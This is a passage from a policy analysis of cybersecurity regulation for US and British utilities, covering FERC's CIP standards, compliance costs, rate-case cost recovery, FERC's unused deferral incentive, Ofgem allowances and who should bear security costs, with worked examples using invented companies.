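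Local distribution, where most customers connect to the grid, is the largest omission from the mandatory standards. Protecting it is up to the states, which often leave it to the utilities.

### The 2026 rule on low-impact systems

In March 2026 FERC approved CIP-003-11, a new version of CIP-003 meant to reduce the risk of an attack on many small sites at once. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) will require companies to check the identity of remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic to and from low-impact sites.

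FERC estimated that each of 1,673 companies would spend 154 hours on paperwork over three years, for a total of about $25 million. It also estimated that each of 406 small companies would spend about $19,000 to put the controls in place, bringing its total, including paperwork, to $33,938. FERC did not consider this a significant burden. It did not estimate what the controls would cost larger companies, although a big utility may have hundreds of low-impact sites.

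FERC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. It reasoned that the new controls target weaknesses a NERC review identified in 2022, and so should lower the risk. The White House office that reviews major regulations did not check FERC's analysis because it decided the rule was not significant enough to examine.

A break-even calculation would have been easy. If every company paid what the small ones do, the total would be $57 million, or $5.7 million a year over ten years. If a blackout costs $3.7 billion, as in the three-day Chicago case, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of one such blackout anywhere in the country by 0.15 percentage points. That seems achievable. If large companies' costs make the total ten times higher, the rule must lower the chance by 1.5 points, and it is much harder to believe it would do that. So the most important missing number is probably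 the rule's cost to a large utility.

Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the rule makes companies detect intruders but sets no deadline for responding to them. FERC replied that companies must already have response plans and that NERC is working on better guidance. Haddad also wanted shared regional security centers and a federal task force for small utilities. FERC said the task force was outside the rule's scope. Shared services deserve more attention than they got, since they could make monitoring affordable for small towns.

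FERC also declined to order a new study of threats to low-impact systems because NERC's roadmap was already under way. The rule therefore relies on a 2022 review that predates the AI tools attackers now use.

### The cost of compliance

In January 2025 FERC (2025) listed the yearly burden of the CIP standards as about 2.2 million hours. That figure later rose to 2.6 million, and in June 2026 FERC asked to cut it to 1.07 million hours, worth $83 million a year. Most of the cut removes double counting, so the 2.2 million figure was probably far too high. The 1.07 million exceeds the 833,369 hours in an earlier 2026 notice almost entirely because it includes one-time work on new standards.

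All of these figures cover only record-keeping. FERC's request lists equipment and start-up costs as zero, and there appears to be no official estimate of what companies spend on the controls themselves. The $83 million is about $50,000 per company, which is trivial for a large utility but could cover much of a part-time security specialist's pay at a small one.

### Internal monitoring and the closed inquiry

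The older CIP standards concentrate on the boundary of a control network. An intruder who gets past it may be able to look around for months, as happened at Littleton. A new standard, CIP-015-1, also requires companies to monitor traffic inside the boundary. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write the standard, and in June 2025 FERC approved it. According to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*, the requirements take effect about three years after approval and many companies have another two years, so some will not have to comply until about 2030.

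When FERC approved the standard, it found that the standard left a gap by omitting systems outside the boundary that control who gets in. NERC must submit a fix by September 1, 2026, according to its *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*. Some commenters objected that extending the standard would not be cost-effective. In NERC's *Project 2025-02 Consideration of Comments* (2025), the drafting team replied that the extra costs would not significantly exceed what companies already spend on internal monitoring, but this does not answer the objection because it leaves out the benefits. FERC expects record-keeping alone under the original standard to cost about $26,000 a year at each of 400 companies.

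FERC had asked some of these questions in June 2020, when it opened an inquiry into whether the standards dealt adequately with data security, detecting and containing intruders, and a coordinated attack on scattered sites. Most of the 24 commenters, many of them utilities or their trade associations, thought the existing and planned standards were enough. FERC's *Potential Enhancements to the Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2025) closed the inquiry in June 2025, on the grounds that later standards had addressed its main concerns.

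That was largely true. But the comments were written before the public knew about Volt Typhoon, and FERC closed the inquiry without estimating how likely a coordinated attack was or what it would cost.

### Outcome-based duties in Britain and the EU

Britain and the European Union rely less on detailed lists. Under Britain's 2018 regulations, large energy companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. Companies and Ofgem can judge the companies' defenses against a National Cyber Security Centre framework of outcomes, such as controlling who can access important systems. The maximum fine is £17 million.

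The EU's 2022 directive on network security, known as NIS2, similarly requires a company to consider its size and exposure, the cost of each measure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their effects on society and the economy. These are nearly the same quantities as in Gordon and Loeb's model with external losses. The directive also lists ten subjects that every covered company must address, including backups and the security of suppliers. Unlike the CIP standards, it applies to local electricity networks and water suppliers above a certain size.

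A duty to take proportionate measures is effective only if the regulator can enforce it well. A company that bears 5% of the loss from an outage has a strong incentive to interpret "proportionate" narrowly, so the regulator needs specialists who can challenge that interpretation.

Flexible rules can also be slow to take effect. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and the following month the European Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not finishing.

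NERC is considering a partial move in the same direction, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). A proposed "100-series" of CIP standards would set security objectives instead of specific controls. The current standards date from a 2006 filing and assume that a company owns its computers, so they fit poorly with cloud computing. A company could choose the old or the new standards for each system, and NERC aims to finish the new ones by the end of 2027. The law firm warns that companies might have to run two compliance programs at once and may depend on a cloud provider for the evidence auditors want.

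### The withdrawn water rule

The federal government tried and failed to set a minimum security standard for American water systems. In March 2023 EPA issued a memorandum telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of public water systems. The memorandum reinterpreted existing rules, and EPA did not ask for public comment first. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that EPA had exceeded its powers and that small systems would struggle with the cost. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

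EPA's policy aimed at a real problem, though the objections to its procedure were serious. EPA inspectors later found water systems that still used default passwords, and the remaining law, Section 1433, does not require anyone to change them. State inspectors, who mostly check pipes, pumps and treatment, might have missed subtle weaknesses but could have caught a shared login. A formal rule with public comment would have taken longer, but it might have survived in court.

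### Can standards keep up with the threat?

The slowest recent change to the CIP standards concerns virtualization, which lets one physical computer do the work of several. NERC began the revision in 2016 and sent it to FERC in July 2024. FERC (2026) approved it in March, and companies must comply from about mid-2028 but may do so earlier. Simpler changes also take years. FERC approved CIP-003-9, which covers suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems, in March 2023, and it became enforceable in April 2026, according to Tenable's *How to prepare for NERC CIP compliance deadlines in 2026 and beyond* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, attacks that used AI tools rose noticeably within about three months.

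NERC's roadmap lists "regulatory lag" among the risks to the grid. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a NERC presentation from July, shows that industry respondents to a survey ranked it 20th out of 21 risks, far below supply chains and ransomware. The survey had only 88 responses, and 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so the lower ranks may not mean much. The respondents also work in the industry that would have to comply if rules were issued faster.

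The delay in writing rules matters less for basic protections, because a rule requiring them can take five years to write and still be useful when it takes effect. Multi-factor authentication and separate control networks helped against human hackers, and they still help against AI tools. NCSC officials thought good practice could have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks.

In January 2026, NERC recommended multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems, and a team began work in May. The last low-impact rule took about five years from the board's first discussion to FERC's approval. At that pace, FERC would approve the new requirement around 2031. Companies would then get more time to comply, so some low-impact systems could go without this protection for five years or more.

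Rules that contain fixed numbers go out of date much faster. One CIP standard gives companies up to 35 days to assess a new software fix, and another 35 days to install it or write a plan for managing the risk. Seventy days was tolerable when attackers needed weeks to exploit a new flaw, but AI has made that time much shorter. Shortening the deadline for installing fixes could backfire, because a hurried update can itself shut down a control system. It would be safer to require a quick temporary measure, such as disconnecting the affected equipment from outside networks, and allow more time for the permanent fix.

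Regulators can also act outside the normal process. NERC can send an alert that recommends action and requires companies to report what they have done. The US Transportation Security Administration issued a binding order to pipeline companies within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, and a second order requiring specific protections two months later. Companies complained that the second order was too rigid for their equipment, and the agency rewrote it in 2022 to focus on outcomes. Temporary orders like these suit specific new threats, as long as they expire or someone reviews them, while permanent standards can cover the basics.

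### Do fixed rules crowd out better spending?

A company with a limited budget may spend it on what auditors check rather than on what reduces risk most. Suppose the utility in the Chicago case has $8 million a year to spend. If it splits the money equally between prevention and the ability to restore power in one day, spending plus the remaining expected loss totals $18.6 million. If rules force it to spend everything on prevention, the total is $22.2 million, so the rules would cost customers $3.6 million a year. The CIP standards are less one-sided because they require recovery plans for the higher tiers, but a plan is much cheaper than spare equipment and regular practice.

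Rules can also delay better technology. NERC's roadmap describes a hypothetical large utility that cancels a cloud-based security system while it waits for guidance, after which an intruder stays on its network for more than 200 days. Real companies do have to work around standards written for computers they own.

Crowding out is a problem only if the company would otherwise have spent the money well. A utility that bears 5% of its customers' losses may prefer to spend nothing, which makes its total in the Chicago case $37 million. The same rigid rules would save its customers almost $15 million a year. On these numbers, the rules are worth having if more than about one in five utilities would otherwise spend nothing.

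The share is probably higher than that among small water systems, where inspectors keep finding basic failures, so a short mandatory list makes sense for them. It may well be lower among large investor-owned electric companies, which mostly meet the standards already and would probably benefit more from outcome-based duties and a regulator with enough specialists to check the results. Under Order No. 893, FERC also offers extra returns for security spending beyond what the CIP standards require.

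## How utilities recover security costs

A standard can require a utility to monitor its control network, but the utility still has to pay for the monitoring. How regulators let it recover the cost influences what it buys. A utility that expects to wait three years to recover its spending, or never to recover some of it, has a reason to delay a purchase that would benefit its customers.

### A security request in a rate case

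The invented company with 200,000 customers wants to buy $8 million of security equipment and employ seven people to monitor it, at a total of $1.4 million a year. Together, the equipment and staff would add $3 million to the first year's revenue requirement.

A utility normally files its request in two versions. The public version gives the totals and a general description, while the confidential one identifies the systems the money would protect and their current weaknesses. The commission's staff, the consumer advocate and their experts can usually read the confidential version after signing a nondisclosure agreement, though utilities sometimes show the most sensitive documents only at their own offices.

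Each side then sends written questions, which the company has to answer. Consumer advocates have little reason to argue that security is unnecessary, so they look for the same problems as in any other budget. Suppose they find that $1.5 million of the equipment duplicates a purchase already in rates, and that two of the seven jobs have been vacant for two years. If the commission removes both items, the first year's increase falls from $3 million to $2.3 million. Advocates can raise both objections without knowing anything about hacking, but arguing that the monitoring system is wrong for this network is much harder, because it takes an expert who has seen the network.

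At the hearing, the commission can clear the room when witnesses discuss confidential material. Its written order explains the decision, with the sensitive parts blacked out. Many cases settle before that point, and a settlement may state only the total rate increase, with no figure for security. This is probably one reason the public record contains few clear rulings on security budgets.

### What a prudence review tests

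A prudence review can come at the end of a rate case or years after the spending. The regulator is not supposed to use hindsight, so a monitoring system that never catches an intruder may still have been a prudent purchase, and a utility that left default passwords on its equipment was imprudent even if nobody broke in.

In many jurisdictions, regulators presume that a utility's spending was prudent until someone presents evidence that raises serious doubt. The utility then has to prove that it was. Critics will struggle to raise that doubt when the details of security spending are secret. Equipment often must also be "used and useful", so customers would not normally pay for security software that the utility bought but never installed.

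Cost recovery is harder to decide after a break-in. Intruders might enter an investor-owned utility through a firewall flaw that had been public for a year, as they did at Littleton, and the utility might ask customers to pay the $2 million cost of removing them. A commission would want to know whether the utility knew about the flaw, whether it had a good reason to delay fixing it (such as planned maintenance) and whether it checked its contractor's work. If the utility cannot justify its conduct, the commission can refuse the part of the cost that prompt updating would have avoided.

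A prudence review only loosely tests the size of a budget. In the Chicago case, the best budget was $8.6 million a year, but spending either $6 million or $12 million would have cost customers less than $0.7 million a year more in total. A reasonable manager could have chosen any of these budgets, so reviewers should approve them all. Reviewers also concentrate on what the company bought. If the company leaves out a worthwhile measure, the commission has no cost to refuse and may not notice the omission until after an outage.

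### The regulators' guidelines

In 2020, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents American state commissions, published guidelines titled *Evaluating the Prudency of Cybersecurity Investments* (Ragazzi, Stefanini and colleagues, 2020). The US government funded the guidelines, which are mainly for regulators in Armenia, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, but NARUC also encourages American regulators to use them.

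The guidelines cover how a regulator can identify security costs, compare them with a benchmark, judge whether they are reasonable and tell whether the measures work. Ragazzi and colleagues also consider who should do each of these jobs, which depends on the form of regulation. Under cost-of-service regulation, the regulator examines the company's costs, while under performance-based regulation it ties payment to results and gives the company more freedom in how to achieve them. The guidelines describe five possible approaches, ranging from checking compliance to relying on the companies' own strategies.

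For benchmarks, the guidelines draw on ESSENCE, an earlier European project that estimated the cost of securing a typical 380 MW generating unit and a transmission operator. These estimates could help a regulator spot a request that is ten times too high, but they are less useful for spotting one that is 30% too high, because networks differ so much in age and design. Ragazzi and colleagues say they aim to provide concepts and methods "rather than prescriptive lists or ready-to-use formulas", so a commission still has to do most of the assessment itself.

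An appendix does include a worked example. Ragazzi (2020), in *Costs and Benefits of Cybersecurity Regulation*, imagines a country with two power regions. Without a security rule, an attack blacks out one region for several hours, and the other stays on by using reserve capacity. With the rule, the same attack makes power more expensive for a while but causes no blackout. The numbers are invented:

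| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of supplying power | 590 | 600 |
| Yearly cost of security | 4 | 12 |
| Extra supply cost during an attack | 1 | 4 |
| Cost of the blackout | 40 | 0 |
| Cost of emergency work | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The rule's yearly cost is the increase in the first two rows:

(600 + 12) − (590 + 4) = 18

The saving from one attack is the fall in the last three:

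(1 + 40 + 0.5) − (4 + 0 + 0.2) = 37.3

The saving from one attack would therefore exceed a year's cost. But Ragazzi warns against comparing the two directly, because the cost is certain and the attack is not. The regulator should instead multiply the saving from each possible attack by the probability of that attack and add up the results. Ragazzi concludes that nobody can yet do this properly, because there are no reliable statistics on incidents.

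The rule pays for itself only if the annual probability of such an attack is at least 48% (18 divided by 37.3), or about one attack every two years. If the blackout cost twice as much, the break-even probability would still be 23%. Both figures are far above the 0.03% to 1.6% that seems plausible for a large American utility. The rate in Ukraine is closer to these figures. Hackers cut power there in at least three of the 11 years from 2015 to 2025, or about 27% of years, but those outages were much smaller than a blackout across half a country.

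More than half of the rule's cost comes from the first row of the table. Ragazzi assumes that new procedures take longer and that a rule may require more reserve capacity, which together add 10 a year to the cost of supplying power. The security measures add only 8. If only those are counted, the break-even probability falls to 21%. A regulator who looked only at a utility's security budget would miss the larger cost, so it would help to ask the company how its security plans will slow down ordinary work.

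### The delay between spending and recovery

Suppose the invented company starts its program just after new rates take effect, three years before the next rate case. In the first year it spends $1.4 million on staff, loses $1 million of the equipment's value to depreciation and misses out on a $0.6 million return. By the end of the third year, the uncollected total is about $8.8 million. Rates normally apply only to the future, so the company can't collect it later. At the next rate case, customers start paying for the remaining $5 million of the equipment's value.

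The company's shareholders supplied half of its $400 million rate base and expect a 10% return, or $20 million a year. A $3 million shortfall in the first year is 15% of that return, before any tax savings. The company may be able to absorb the shortfall if sales are growing or other costs are falling, but otherwise its cheapest option is to wait.

Delay also has a benefit, because a company that keeps its savings until the next rate case has good reason to negotiate a cheaper monitoring contract. But it also keeps what it saves by leaving a security job unfilled, and customers may never notice.

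Regulators have several ways to shorten the wait:

| Method | When the company is paid | Main danger for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Rates based on past costs | After the next rate case | The company postpones security work |
| Rates based on forecast costs | As it spends, if the forecast is right | They pay for work that never happens |
| Rider, a separate charge that changes between cases | Usually within about a year | The company has less reason to control the cost |
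| Deferral, which records the cost for later | After the next rate case, often with a return | Costs build up out of sight |

Indiana combines two of these methods. Its law lets electric companies collect 80% of the approved cost of meeting federal requirements through a rider, and they defer the other 20% until the next rate case. The law is broad enough to cover the CIP standards. It speeds up payment for mandatory security work but not for work beyond what the standards require.

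### Disputes in Missouri and Virginia

In 2015, Missouri's commission considered a request from Kansas City Power & Light to defer security costs using a tracker. The company expected its spending on the CIP standards and other cybersecurity work to rise. A tracker records the difference between what a company spends and the amount built into its rates, so that later rates can recover a shortfall or return an excess.

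The commission refused. It reasoned that regulators should use trackers sparingly, because they weaken a company's incentive to manage its costs, and that these costs were not extraordinary enough to justify one. The company appealed, and a state court upheld the decision in 2016.

The commission had a good argument for wages and routine updates, since a company can forecast those costs and should have to control them. The argument is weaker for a sudden change in the threat, such as the rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026, which no company could have included in a forecast filed two years earlier. A tracker limited to one named threat, with an end date, would avoid most of the commission's objections.

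In 2018 Dominion Energy Virginia asked its state commission to approve in advance a multibillion-dollar, ten-year plan to modernize its grid. In January 2019 the commission approved the part covering cyber and physical security and the related telecommunications. It rejected most of the rest, including smart meters, because the company had not shown that the costs were justified.

FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), known as Order No. 893, records that one group of utilities cited $910.3 million in security spending over ten years, including $154.4 million in the first three. The total combines computers, fences and communication lines, so the public cannot tell how much of it was for cybersecurity. The case suggests that security spending is easier to get approved than other grid spending. If so, companies have a reason to label other projects as security, and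 a commission should ask for separate totals.

### Why a company may prefer equipment

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out how a company's choices change when it earns a return on equipment but not on wages or subscriptions. Let r be the return that investors actually require and s the return that the regulator allows. If s is higher than r, every extra dollar in the rate base brings a profit of s − r a year. The company therefore behaves as if capital cost less than r:

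Cost of capital as the company sees it = r − λ(s − r) ÷ (1 − λ)

Here λ is a number between zero and one that measures how tightly the regulator's limit constrains the company. If s equals r, the second term is zero and the bias disappears. The company uses too much capital only to the extent that the regulator allows a higher return than investors need, and a regulator can rarely be sure what return they need.

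Suppose the company can buy its $8 million of equipment or pay $1.3 million a year for an outside service that does the same job for eight years. At a 7.5% discount rate, the service costs customers about $7.6 million in today's money, $0.4 million less than the equipment. But if investors require only 6.5%, the equipment earns shareholders and lenders an extra $360,000 over the eight years, while the service earns them nothing. The company therefore has a financial reason to buy the equipment, even though it costs customers more.

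Economists have found mixed evidence of this bias in utilities' accounts. The sums spent on security are also small, so a utility that wanted to enlarge its rate base would do better to build a $50 million substation. The bias may therefore distort the choice between a security device and a service less than it lowers the priority of both.

The problem has probably grown as suppliers have moved from selling software to renting it, because a program that a utility once bought and added to its rate base may now be a yearly expense. In 2016 NARUC passed a resolution encouraging state commissions to consider treating the two more equally. Some regulators are looking at the bias more broadly. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order On MEA Petition* (2026) requires electric companies to respond to a state agency's request for a strategy that "prioritizes flexible, optimized, lower-cost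 grid solutions over expensive capital projects". The petition suggests tying payment to outcomes such as how quickly a utility connects new customers or generators. Regulators can measure connection times, but they have no comparable measure of attacks that did not happen.

### FERC's incentive for voluntary spending

In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress directed FERC to reward utilities for buying advanced security technology and for joining programs that share information about threats. Congress required the reward to apply to interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.

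#### The bonus that FERC dropped

In September 2022 FERC proposed two rewards, one of which was a bonus of two percentage points on the return that shareholders earn on eligible equipment. FERC usually gives smaller bonuses for transmission lines. It argued that security projects cost so little by comparison that only a larger bonus would affect a utility's decisions.

The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported the bonus. Consumer advocates, public power companies and several state commissions opposed it. Michigan's commission pointed out that the financial risk of an attack was already a much stronger incentive than the bonus. Iowa's regulators thought the bonus could encourage companies to buy technology they did not need. Ohio's consumer advocate suggested 25 to 50 basis points instead of 200. Others disputed the claim that security spending was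 small, citing the Dominion figures and more than $137 million of capital investment by Duke Energy.

The bonus would have been tiny for most projects. On $3 million of equipment, half of it financed by shareholders, a bonus of two percentage points would be $30,000 in the first year and less each year after that. American Electric Power, a large utility holding company, proposed a smaller bonus, perhaps half a percentage point, on a company's whole transmission rate base. If the invented company's $400 million rate base were all transmission, that would be worth $1 million a year. Executives would notice that amount, but customers would be paying extra for poles and wires that already exist.

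FERC dropped the bonus in its final rule of April 2023. It reasoned that much security spending goes to expenses such as training, monitoring and software subscriptions, and that the other reward would encourage this spending without unduly raising customers' costs.

#### The five-year deferral

The surviving reward lets a utility treat an eligible expense as a regulatory asset. The company collects the money over up to five years and earns a return on the part it has not yet collected. If it defers $3 million for five years and earns 10% on each year's opening balance, the sums in millions of dollars are:

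| Year | Opening balance | Return | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Total | | 0.90 | 3.90 |

The company has already spent the $3 million and must wait to get it back, so some or all of the $900,000 compensates its investors for the delay. If they require a 7.5% return, that compensation is $675,000 and the remaining $225,000 is extra profit, but if they require 10%, it takes the full $900,000.

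Ohio's consumer advocate objected that customers would pay more in total than if the company collected the cost in one year. FERC replied that customers gain from paying later. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on the interest rate a customer pays or earns elsewhere. A household with credit card debt at 20% is better off paying the utility's 10% over five years, while one with savings that earn 4% is better off paying at once.

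#### What qualifies

An expense has to meet two conditions. It must materially improve security, and no law, standard or settlement may already require it. FERC presumes that anything on its prequalified list is a material improvement. The list in the final rule had two items:

- Participation in the Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP).
- Monitoring inside a company's own networks.

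For anything else, the utility has to prove its case for each investment. It can also claim the reward for complying with a CIP standard early, after FERC has approved it but before it takes effect.

The expense must be new, so a utility generally cannot claim for work it began more than three months before applying. This stops companies from being rewarded for what they already do. A utility can defer its expenses from the first five years and spread each year's over up to five years. For information-sharing programs, it can keep deferring expenses after the fifth year, and a utility that joined years ago can still claim the future costs of membership. Some commenters objected that a permanent reward was pointless for companies that had already joined, but FERC thought Congress had intended it.

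If the work becomes mandatory, the reward stops and the company has to take the remaining balance out of its rate base. This affects internal monitoring, which the CIP standards will require at many sites from about 2028. FERC acknowledged that the industry teams who draft standards might ask for later deadlines so that companies could collect the reward for longer, and said it would consider whether the deadline was reasonable when it reviewed each standard.

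FERC left natural gas and oil pipelines out of the rule because Congress had asked only for electricity incentives. It also excluded companies that sell power at market prices unless they file a rate based on their costs. It considered paying utilities for results, but no commenter clearly supported this, and FERC found that the success of a security investment is hard to observe. Commissioner James Danly dissented, arguing that the rule did too little to strengthen the grid's defenses, according to Mondaq's *FERC Again Aims to Enhance Grid Reliability*.

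#### Why nobody applied

FERC expected about 50 applications a year from the roughly 1,669 eligible utilities. According to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024), none had applied by September 27, 2024, almost 15 months after the rule took effect. No application appears to have been reported since then. The regulation, as published in the eCFR, the government's online code, still offers only the deferral.

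Morgan Lewis, a law firm that works for energy companies, thinks the reward is too small for the effort. Most eligible projects cost a few million dollars. An applicant must make a complicated rate filing, which opponents can protest. If FERC sends the dispute to a hearing, legal fees could exceed the reward. The firm also blames the short prequalified list and the treatment of companies that sell power at market prices.

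The arithmetic supports the law firm's first point. FERC estimated that an application would cost $7,280 and each annual report $3,640, or about $25,500 for an application and five reports. Most security spending protects the whole company, and only the share that belongs to transmission qualifies. If that share is 10%, a $3 million program puts $300,000 into the deferral. At the rates above, the reward is $22,500 over five years, less than the paperwork costs even if nobody objects.

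But the small reward may not be the only reason. Many transmission owners use formula rates, which FERC allows to change every year as costs change. These companies already recover their security expenses quickly, so the deferral would make them wait longer for their cash in exchange for a return. California parties similarly argued that utilities could already recover the costs of CRISP easily. If they are right, a larger bonus would mostly have paid companies for things they were going to buy anyway.

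The rule also could not apply where the evidence of weak security is strongest. FERC has no authority over water systems or over the retail rates that pay for local electricity networks. Many small municipal utilities and cooperatives have no rate on file with FERC. These small utilities might have been the most likely to respond to extra money, but a return on a deferred expense would mean little to a utility with no shareholders.

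### Ofgem's allowances for 2026 to 2031

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, approves most security funding in advance. Its current price control runs from April 2026 to March 2031 and covers the companies that own the electricity transmission lines and the gas networks. Local electricity networks have a separate price control until March 2028. Before the current period started, each company submitted a plan that included its security work, and Ofgem decided how much to allow.

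Ofgem treats these allowances differently from the rest of the budget. A company that does ordinary work for less than its allowance normally keeps a share of the saving, and customers get the rest. Security money is for agreed work, and the company has to return any it doesn't spend on that work. The company therefore can't raise its profits by cutting security, as the hypothetical American company could by leaving a job unfilled.

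Ofgem adds a set proportion of a company's total spending to the asset base on which the company earns a return. The proportion depends much less on whether the company bought or rented a server, so the bias toward buying equipment should be weaker than under American cost-of-service regulation.

A threat that changed noticeably in three months of 2026 is hard to forecast over five years. Ofgem therefore allows re-openers, procedures for changing an allowance during the period. A company can use one to ask for more money if a new threat or legal duty makes its original plan inadequate. In the United States, a state-regulated utility in the same position would often have to start a rate case, seek a rider or wait.

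Ofgem consults the public on most of its price control decisions, but it settles the details of security allowances with each company in private. Consumer groups therefore cannot test a company's evidence the way an American consumer advocate can under a confidentiality agreement. Customers have to trust that Ofgem's specialists asked the right questions. Ofgem has an advantage in reviewing these allowances because it also oversees the companies' security duties and can compare several companies' plans. Few American state commissions could do the same review without outside help.

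### How much secrecy is necessary

A utility has good reasons to hide the names of its systems, their flaws and when it will fix them, but these reasons do not justify hiding its whole security budget. Dominion's totals have been public for years, and knowing them seems unlikely to help an attacker. A commission could publish each company's total, split among staff, equipment and recovery, and keep the rest confidential. Very small utilities may need an exception, because it would help an attacker to know that a utility spends nothing on monitoring.

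Judging whether the money was well spent takes someone with technical knowledge who can see the confidential version and does not work for the utility; published totals are not enough. If a commission paid an independent expert $150,000 to review the $3 million program, and the review led to the $0.7 million of cuts described earlier, the savings would cover the fee within three months. The expert might also find that the company had asked for too little, which a consumer advocate has less reason to look for.

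Secrecy does the most harm when the commission has no security specialists and the consumer advocate cannot afford any. No one able to criticize the confidential filing then reads it, and the commission approves the costs because it presumes spending is prudent unless someone shows otherwise. A state in that situation would do better to share a few experts with neighboring states than to make its utilities' files public.

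### Paying in advance without overpaying

Advance funding removes the delay but encourages gold-plating, or spending more than the job needs because customers will cover it. Ofgem's rule that companies must return unspent money can make this worse. Suppose a company has a £10 million allowance for agreed work that it could do for £8 million. Because it would have to return the £2 million saving, it would gain nothing by being efficient and may find a way to spend the full £10 million. If it could keep half the saving, it would gain £1 million by spending less.

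Letting the company keep half the saving carries a larger risk, because regulators can't easily tell an efficient security program from a neglected one. The company could also gain £1 million by skipping £2 million of useful work. Ofgem can check that a new power line exists and works, but a poorly run monitoring center may look like a good one until someone breaks in.

By the rough Chicago figures, overspending by half costs customers about $1 million a year, underspending by half costs about $2 million, and spending nothing costs almost $15 million. This supports paying in advance and accepting some waste.

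But they depend on the 1% yearly risk. If the true risk of that blackout is 0.1%, the best budget is zero and the $8.6 million program wastes more than $6 million a year. Advance funding is therefore easiest to defend for cheap measures that pay for themselves even at a low risk, such as prompt updates and separate control networks. For expensive measures, a regulator could approve the first year or two and make the rest depend on a reassessment of the threat, as Ofgem's re-openers do for increases. American commissions could combine this with a two-way deferral, so customers get back whatever the company does not spend.

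## Who should pay: customers, taxpayers, shareholders or others

Customers usually pay a utility's security costs through their bills, whether the utility collects the money at once or over several years. But others also benefit from a secure grid, and customers did not create most of the risk. Taxpayers, shareholders, software makers and data centers could each pay part of the cost.

The cost per customer depends heavily on the size of the utility. The best budget for the Chicago area when AI doubles the threat is $14.2 million a year, or about $3.60 for each of 4 million customers. If a hypothetical rural cooperative spends $500,000 a year, that comes to $25 for each of its 20,000 members. A home that uses 9,500 kWh a year at 15 cents per kWh pays $1,425, so the charge would raise its annual bill by 0.25% in Chicago and by 1.8% at the cooperative.

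### Customers

The argument for charging customers is that people who use a service should pay what it costs to provide, and a reliable supply requires some protection from attack. Customers also suffer most of the loss in an outage, so they get most of the benefit of preventing one. In the Chicago case, the $14.2 million program cuts the yearly chance of a $3.7 billion blackout from 2% to 0.52%. This reduces expected losses by about $55 million a year, or almost $14 per customer, for a charge of $3.60 each.

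The cooperative's members get a much worse deal. They and their families number about 50,000 people, so at FEMA's $199 a day per person, a two-week blackout would cost them about $139 million. If the program halves the yearly chance of that blackout from 0.2% to 0.1%, it is worth $139,000 a year to them, or $7 per member, compared with the $25 each would pay.

The program could still be worth buying if, like Littleton's monitoring, it also protects people elsewhere, and they gain at least $361,000 a year from it. The members could then pay up to $7 each and outsiders the rest. If outsiders gain less than that, the program isn't worth buying, whoever pays, because a grant lowers the price to the cooperative without making the equipment any more useful.

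### Taxpayers

The usual argument for public money goes like this:

1. Taxpayers pay to defend the country against foreign governments.
2. Foreign governments are among those who attack utilities.
3. Therefore taxpayers should pay for at least part of utilities' defenses.

Volt Typhoon's long stay at Littleton supports the second premise. But it is hard to work out what share taxpayers should pay, because the same firewall update keeps out both spies and criminals. In the invented four-step example, a state-backed team accounted for 80% of the outage risk, so taxpayers might pay 80% of the cost. If AI gave criminals the same skills, the state team's share of the risk would fall to about 1%, yet the utility would need much the same defenses.

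Benefits to people outside the utility's territory are a better reason to use tax money. Divided among all federal tax returns, the cooperative's $500,000 would come to about a third of a cent each.

The main objection to public funding is that it can replace money the utility would have spent anyway. If the cooperative was going to spend $139,000 and then receives a grant for the full $500,000, taxpayers have paid $139,000 for work the cooperative would have funded itself. Requiring the utility to pay a share of the cost reduces this problem, but the poorest utilities find it hardest to raise their share.

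### Shareholders

Shareholders of the hypothetical company with 200,000 customers expect a 10% return, well above what a government bond pays, partly because they take more risk. An unexpected rise in security costs is arguably one of those risks, so shareholders should bear it. Some companies may also have neglected basic security, and customers had no say in that.

But investors can demand a higher return. The company's security program costs $3 million in its first year, and its shareholders have invested $200 million. If the regulator always made them absorb such costs, they might demand 11.5% instead of 10%, which would cost customers the same $3 million.

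The argument from neglect is more convincing. Suppose a company's rates included $200,000 a year for someone to install software updates, and it left the job vacant for three years. Customers have already paid $600,000 for work nobody did. If the company now asks for money to catch up, shareholders should pay the first $600,000, just as a commission can refuse to pass on an imprudent cost to customers.

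Shareholders could also be liable for customers' losses in an outage. Most US utilities' terms of service limit this liability, often to cases of gross negligence. Full liability would give a company a strong reason to prevent attacks, but even half of a $3.7 billion loss could bankrupt many utilities. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing more than $30 billion in wildfire claims.

None of this applies to the cooperative, whose members own it. Making its owners pay means charging them the same $25.

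### Software makers and AI developers

There is a good case that whoever can remove a risk most cheaply should pay to remove it. If a software maker can fix a flaw for $100,000, while 500 utilities would each have to spend $5,000 to work around it, leaving it to the utilities costs $2.4 million more. But the maker has little reason to fix the flaw if its license rules out claims for damage, as software licenses commonly do.

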